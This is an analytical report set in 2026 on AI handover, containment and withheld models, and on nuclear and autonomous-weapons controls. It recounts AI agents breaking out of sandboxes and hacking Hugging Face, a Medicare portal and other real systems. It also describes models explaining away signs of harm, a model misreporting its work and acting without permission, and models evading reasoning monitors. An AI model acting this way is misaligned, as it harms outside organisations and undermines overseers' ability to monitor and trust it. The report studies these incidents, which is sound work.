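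Mills connected this view with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Rivals disagreed with turning control over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

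Amodei answered the same day. Castro quotes him as saying it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report, which Amodei thought had blurred the difference between an AI governing society and an AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

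Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei would also consider restricting how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and slowing or stopping some deployments so that people could adapt to job losses. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

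That accusation has some merit. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Two days later it opened Dots to every ChatGPT Plus subscriber. OpenAI could reply that a dot only completes tasks and doesn't govern anyone, but Amodei makes the same distinction, so the two companies seem to disagree less than their public statements suggest.

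Observers disagree about whether Amodei meant what he said. The Straits Times notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Williams also thinks that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the post consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. He also thinks that the companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for superintelligence, so their preferences may matter less.

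It is also hard to separate carrying out tasks from governing. Allocating hospital beds is a task an AI could do, and so is deciding which benefit claims to investigate. If enough public offices delegate enough such tasks, AI systems will be making much of what people experience as government policy, although no parliament voted to let them govern. Amodei's rule would stop somebody from handing over authority all at once, but it might not stop the gradual drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

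People who favour handing some decisions to AI want a system to prove trustworthy first. Teslo quotes Alexander's scenario, in which people build a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned before letting it choose a direction for humanity. She doubts that anyone could determine this. A self-driving car's good record is evidence that it is safe, but a superintelligence's might not be, because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to. Someone who wrongly trusted such a system after testing it would not have been dumb in Pinker's sense.

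## When developers meant to contain a system, did the containment hold?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to give them that access, and they were running inside a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. Several more breaches involving agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic came to light over the next two months. Some of those agents already had an internet connection, so they hadn't escaped from anything.

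### Six weeks of missed warnings

That spring OpenAI had started training several research models it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents in these runs were supposed to have no internet access, but in late May one team saw an agent using the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The people who handled the outage fixed the faults they found and rebuilt the service, but they didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen. Testing then resumed, and when the rebuilt service came back on 8 July, agents were on the internet again the same day.

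The tests were hacking exercises, which OpenAI uses to find out how dangerous a model could be. It ran the models with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. The 898 exercises included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Between 9 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part, though people had previously believed it was one or two.

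Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until 19 July. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's network and gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and publicly identified itself as the source on 21 July. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them was in doubt. The timeline OpenAI published in August largely supports her point.

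OpenAI had a sensible reason to weaken the safeguards, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It is less clear why it didn't run its monitoring software on these tests. That software read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most internal programming work. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned from the incident.

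OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but limited them to events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. That period covers the attack but leaves out the sighting in May, most of the response to the outage, and the alarm on 19 July. The public account of OpenAI's decisions at those points therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

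If that account is right, the people who let testing resume at OpenAI didn't understand what they were accepting. This differs somewhat from the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers knew about the faulty joint and accepted it. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but had never sealed it completely because agents need some outside software to do their work. This is a small version of the problem with Alice.

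### The Medicare portal

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records for similar episodes and found one from June. An agent researching medical spending had failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, so it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It took aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

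OpenAI's researchers were using this agent to do research on the internet, so it hadn't escaped from a sandbox, but it did get round the blocks it met there. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives the agents stored copies of web pages instead. That suggests the researchers could have managed without the live web in June.

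OpenAI was also slow to report the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, about three months after it happened.

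OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (quoted in Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The delay probably did little harm here, but a similar delay would matter a great deal if someone outside the company had to act quickly to undo the damage.

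### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets, in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and neither had checked the connection properly. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

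Anthropic at first described this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had been told everything around them was simulated and seemed to believe it. In September it withdrew much of that defence. Anthropic now thinks the models were biased towards interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and were reckless about the harm they might do. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic initially presented this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the exercise, the model usually continued the attack.

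Closing the connection and correcting the instructions would fix the problem if the models had merely been misled. But if they tend to explain away signs that they are doing harm, some of the danger will remain whenever another connection turns out to be open.

In a similar test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, deliberately switched on internet access, then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer tests models this way.

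The table shows how long the two companies took to discover what their agents had done, and to tell the organisations affected.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
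| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September |

Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". It reported the first three that quickly once it knew about them, but the earliest was about three months old by then, and the fourth, which Anthropic's first search had missed, was about seven months old. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed anything either, and a promise to report promptly is much less useful if nobody is looking for breaches.

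Only the Hugging Face attack clearly began with agents defeating a sandbox that their developer had set up and checked. LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes were leaky, fits that case well. Anthropic's case, in which there was hardly a sandbox at all, is arguably worse for the idea that sensible people will contain a dangerous system, because closing an internet connection is about the easiest precaution there is, and two specialist companies each failed to make sure it was closed.

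### Tighter rules

Both companies changed a good deal afterwards. OpenAI shut down the prototype mainly responsible for the attack, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. New rules also address what went wrong in early July by specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

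The pause didn't slow OpenAI's products for long. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September, the month after it described these measures, but then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep those models off the internet by default, and verify this before every test. They must also tell the model what is off limits, not just that it has no access.

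Anthropic had been fairly cautious about security in general. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But that effort left out the tests, especially those that other companies ran for Anthropic. The trouble was in another company's network while Anthropic was watching its own, so this was not a case of a reckless developer ignoring an obvious danger.

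Australia's government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. No mandatory reporting rule required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner, but the company told the inquiry that it would support such a rule.

### Why the damage was limited

A lot of evidence supports the optimistic reading. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data, and the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customers. Most of the 17,600 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face failed. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. It also reviewed recent tests run inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it shouldn't. One company's disclosure led another to investigate, and both then tightened their rules.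 This is how Pinker says societies learn to make technology safe.

Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives for publicising the attack. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called its statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company selling AI may well benefit from a story about how powerful its product is. But Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI did and published its own detailed account, so the evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's marketing.

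One of the outside investigators was much more worried. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. The attack was not the only such case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

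The agents' aims seem to have limited the damage more than the containment did. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and some refused to join the attack. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. If the agents had been trying to do lasting harm, OpenAI would still not have noticed until 19 July. These incidents are therefore strong evidence against the premise that containment works when people try it, but much weaker evidence against the hope that models will behave well enough for people to survive a containment failure.

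Newer models give that hope some support. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent. An earlier simulation, based on one of the real incidents, had shown a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models.

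The large fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent makes each remaining gap in a sandbox less dangerous. If a developer ran 10,000 tests and one in a hundred had a gap that the model could use, 39 of those 100 gaps would lead to a breach at the older model's rate, and about three would at the newer model's rate. Three breaches would still be a problem if each could be another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The number of usable gaps can also grow, because a more capable model can find ways out of a sandbox that its developers had tested and thought secure, as OpenAI's did.

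The test may also make the newer model look better than it is. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Pogorelec reports that, in Anthropic's view, this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. During the real incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 kept insisting that the internet was a simulation.

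## What have developers and governments refused to release or hand over?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each withheld a powerful model from the public because they thought it was dangerous. The United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These refusals are the best evidence for the argument, because people saw a danger and held back, as Pinker and LeCun expected. How reassuring they are depends on how long they lasted and whether others could go ahead instead.

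### GPT-2 in 2019

Developers began withholding models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-2 now looks harmless, but it wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. In what developers call a staged release, they give a model to a few vetted users first, and to others later or with safeguards added. OpenAI did some of this by sharing the larger versions early with research partners.

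OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nearly nine months. After six months, in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own equivalent copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. After that, OpenAI's refusal achieved little. In November, OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Willison, who didn't have access, thought the security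 risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic planned to withhold such models only temporarily. In the announcement that Willison quotes, it said it eventually wanted to let its users deploy them "at scale", once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

That took about two months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, announced two versions of the same underlying model. Anybody could use Fable 5, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on certain topics, such as some kinds of hacking. Anthropic set this safeguard to be cautious, and expected it to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of people who defend networks and run infrastructure.

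Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions. Anyone has been able to use Fable 5.2 since 9 November, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. The less guarded version is now easier to get because organisations that Anthropic did not select in April can apply.

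This policy is sensible, and probably close to what Pinker would expect of a careful company. In April Anthropic withheld a whole model, but since June it has mostly blocked certain answers from a model that anyone can pay to use. A withheld model can reach the public only if someone steals it, whereas people can get blocked answers whenever the filter fails.

### GPT-6 Astra

A few months later, in August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

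OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains what worried the company about Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built a browser attack that let it run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file.

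OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Its training pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, but some larger runs stayed on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop an agent partway through a task.

The tests suggest the delay was useful. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest hacking exercises, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in the version customers use, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

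However, someone seeking help with an attack can ask more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. Real attackers would find it harder, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches high-risk accounts more closely. But because attackers can retry, a filter that stops about nine requests in ten is much weaker than keeping the model private.

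When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

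OpenAI's rules were once stricter. The first version of its safety framework, from 2023, barred it from releasing a model still rated High after safeguards, and from further developing one still rated Critical. Under the current version, OpenAI released Astra, a Critical model, because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra might also have passed the old test, which took safeguards into account too. But someone reading the framework in 2023 could reasonably have expected a Critical rating to stop a model for longer than several weeks.

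### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest refusal by a developer came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

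Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. She said it also sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes her saying it "didn't quite meet the bar".

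This is better evidence for the argument than the earlier cases because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over how the model itself behaved. It had withheld GPT-2 and delayed the first Astra mainly because of what people might do with them, or because their abilities called for stronger protection. Researchers found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in testing, and the company responded by giving up a product that was nearly ready to sell. Pinker said that sane designers would test their systems, and LeCun said that if a system isn't safe, you don't build it. OpenAI had already built this one, but withholding it was the next best option.

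OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure to look careful. Three days earlier it had paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case the agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before executives were due to meet President Trump. This doesn't make the refusal insincere, but a company under less pressure might be less willing to hold back a model.

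Zeff reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model, while Beaumont reported a delay. Both were partly right, because OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it from the first day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The refusal did not cover every GPT-6.1 model, since OpenAI had published safety tests for a smaller one, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

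*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so OpenAI seems to have undone most of the damage. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is a form of dishonesty, and it resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

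GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both changes make a good test result less reassuring. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, the tests become more misleading and the problem becomes harder. He is probably right to want models that can do more damage to misbehave less often. A company that compares each new model only with the last one could also let its standards slip without noticing, as NASA did with its O-rings.

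### How much time one developer's refusal buys

The table shows how long each model or version stayed out of general use.

| Model | Who had to wait | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | The public | Nearly 9 months | OpenAI published it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | All but about 150 organisations | About 2 months | Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards |
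| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Several weeks | OpenAI released it with more safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's customers | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it after 50 days |
| Mythos 5.2 | Organisations without approval, and individuals | Since 9 November | The restriction is still in force |

Even if one developer never releases a dangerous capability, its refusal only delays access until someone else offers it. Developers of open-weight models matter most because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the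 gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Suppose a developer gives a new hacking model to defenders at once, and to the public with safeguards after W months. An open-weight model with the same ability appears after L months. If there is a probability q that attackers can get past the safeguards as soon as the public release happens, the defenders' expected head start is

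qW + (1 − q)L.

With W at 2 months, as for Mythos Preview, and L at 6.5 months, the head start depends on the safeguards as follows:

| Chance that attackers defeat the safeguards | Expected head start |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 5.4 months |
| 50% | 4.3 months |
| 100% | 2 months |

If the developer never released the model to the public, the head start would be 6.5 months however good its safeguards were. Never releasing it publicly therefore gains at most 4.5 months over what Anthropic did, and nothing if the safeguards work. This makes Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 in June look more reasonable. By the same estimate, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have appeared in October or November 2026.

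These figures are rough. The gap is an average between public models, and Mythos Preview may have been further ahead than usual. Developers of open-weight models may also train on the leading models' outputs (distillation). If so, withholding a model slows its imitators, and an open equivalent would take longer to appear than the formula suggests. But a rival company may release a similar closed model with weaker safeguards long before an open one appears.

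The value of a few months' head start depends on how people use it. The maker of a web browser can repair a flaw and send the update to most users within days. Hospitals and power companies often run equipment that nobody has updated for years, and six months won't help them much unless somebody replaces the equipment. Training a model to behave better can also take longer than a rival is prepared to wait.

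The calculation is different for GPT-6.1 Astra. Criminals can do as much harm with any other model that has the same abilities, but a rival's model may not share one model's tendency to lie to its users and exceed its instructions. By dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI permanently spared its customers the harm that model would have done. This kind of refusal is more valuable than the open-weight gap implies, as long as the replacement is better.

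### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made their firmest statement about nuclear weapons, the most extreme kind of access an AI could be given. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use these weapons, the first time the American and Chinese governments had said this together. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in December 2024 Congress put a similar statement of policy into the annual defence law.

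The Lima agreement is a declaration with no inspections or penalties, and either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could assess whether an attack was under way, estimate how many minutes were left and rank the possible responses, and a president who chose the top one would still have made the decision. The 2022 American policy goes further, requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But a person who passes on an AI system's assessment without being able to check it might satisfy that wording.

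Nobody has really tested this refusal. Leaders would gain little from letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war, and they would lose their most important power. The agreement therefore supports Pinker's claim that people will not hand an AI control of everything at once, but it is little evidence of how they will handle smaller kinds of access that are useful to them. The temptation to hand over this decision could also grow if faster missiles left leaders hardly any time to respond.

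Condon reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Trump soon made clear that he planned no crackdown at home and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI paused its training the same week, but it did so voluntarily and could decide when to resume.

### Autonomous weapons

Militaries have much more to gain from weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's rules for these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

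The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, though people sometimes wrongly describe it as a ban on weapons without a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships from a mass missile attack, don't need the review. Unlike the statement on nuclear weapons, the directive binds the Pentagon's staff, but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

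International rules on autonomous weapons don't exist yet. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

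Nine days later, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the American military's drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If both timetables hold, it will have been operating for about a year when the experts in Geneva have to finish their draft. The military is building an organisation around these weapons while governments are still deciding what kind of rules to write. The new command doesn't prove that the Pentagon will remove humans from decisions to kill, since many drones have human operators.

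### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which already used Claude, demanded that Anthropic let it use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before.

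After Anthropic's refusal, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Anthropic and the government still worked together in some areas. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to network defenders in June, it did so "in collaboration with the US government", according to its announcement.

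Competition between developers limited what this achieved. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said it had similar red lines, but the contract language it published rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve every strike, so this promise adds little to rules the Pentagon already controls. OpenAI also said it would run its models only on its own cloud servers, which would make them hard to build into a drone. That may be the stronger protection, though it wouldn't prevent a model from choosing targets remotely.

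Anthropic's refusal was also conditional. Amodei argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, so a more reliable model could remove his objection.

### Which refusals held

The Pentagon tried hard to overturn Anthropic's refusal, the only one here to face such pressure from a powerful customer. Anthropic kept refusing at considerable cost, which should count against the cynical view that companies always give way for money. OpenAI has also kept to its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic still restricts the Mythos models that have fewer safeguards, although that restriction is recent and Anthropic has been giving more organisations access.

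Developers only delayed public access to the capabilities of GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The public eventually got either the model itself or another of the same class, after weeks or a couple of months in the two cases from 2026. Such delays can still prevent a great deal of harm if developers and defenders use them well, as OpenAI seems to have done with Astra. But they don't support the idea that developers will recognise a dangerous ability and keep it from the public for good.

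The nuclear declaration has lasted two years, but nobody has had much reason to break it. Directive 3000.09 prohibits very little, and the Geneva talks have so far produced only a plan to negotiate. No binding international limit yet prevents the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human's approval, and the Pentagon could by itself change any American limit that does.

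## How well have nuclear weapons been kept under control?

Governments have been guarding nuclear weapons since 1945, while AI developers first withheld a model in 2019. Everyone in charge of nuclear weapons knew they were dangerous, so if common sense is enough to keep a technology under control, it should have been enough here. As far as is publicly known, no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorization. Yet for years at a time governments left their bombs with weak locks or none, usually because stronger locks would have made the bombs harder to use.

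### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever its government orders it to, and at no other time. Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the American coded locks, explains in *Always/Never* that a weapon may sit unused for decades and must then be ready as soon as the president orders its use. It must also never detonate because of accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice.

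The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help with one demand tend to hurt the other. Suppose that any of a country's headquarters can order a launch, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing its power. With one headquarters, the country can retaliate only 30 per cent of the time. With ten independent ones, it can retaliate 97 per cent of the time, but the yearly risk of misuse is ten times as high. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, as saying that governments had asked their nuclear commands "to do the impossible". *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more strictly than ordinary ones, which can make the other two harder to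 reconcile.

American planners had reason to worry about "always". Blair (2014) describes declassified studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. President Eisenhower therefore authorised several commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they had no time to call Washington, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. A few weeks after taking office, his successor, John F. Kennedy, was warned that a subordinate who couldn't reach him could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Isegoria's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* reproduces that warning from an article by the journalist Eric Schlosser.

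### The sentry and the coded lock

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one air base, Agnew saw West German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs, with a young American soldier on guard. According to *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot the bombs.

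American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons until hostilities began. After visiting 15 installations in eight countries, the committee called that custody "fictional", according to a State Department summary published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The committee wanted a new way of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse.

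Agnew brought Congress an early version of what became the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded switch inside the weapon that blocks its arming circuits. Two people each knew half of a four-digit code. They plugged a decoder into the weapon and entered the digits, and the switch took up to two and a half minutes to unlock. Whoever held the weapon could no longer use it without the code, and someone far away could keep that code.

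The armed services opposed the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that readiness mattered more. In July 1961 a State Department lawyer, John Pender, reviewed a paper in which the Chiefs concluded that all was well and nothing needed to change. According to archive notes reprinted by OpEdNews, what disturbed Pender most was the paper's tenor, which suggested that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

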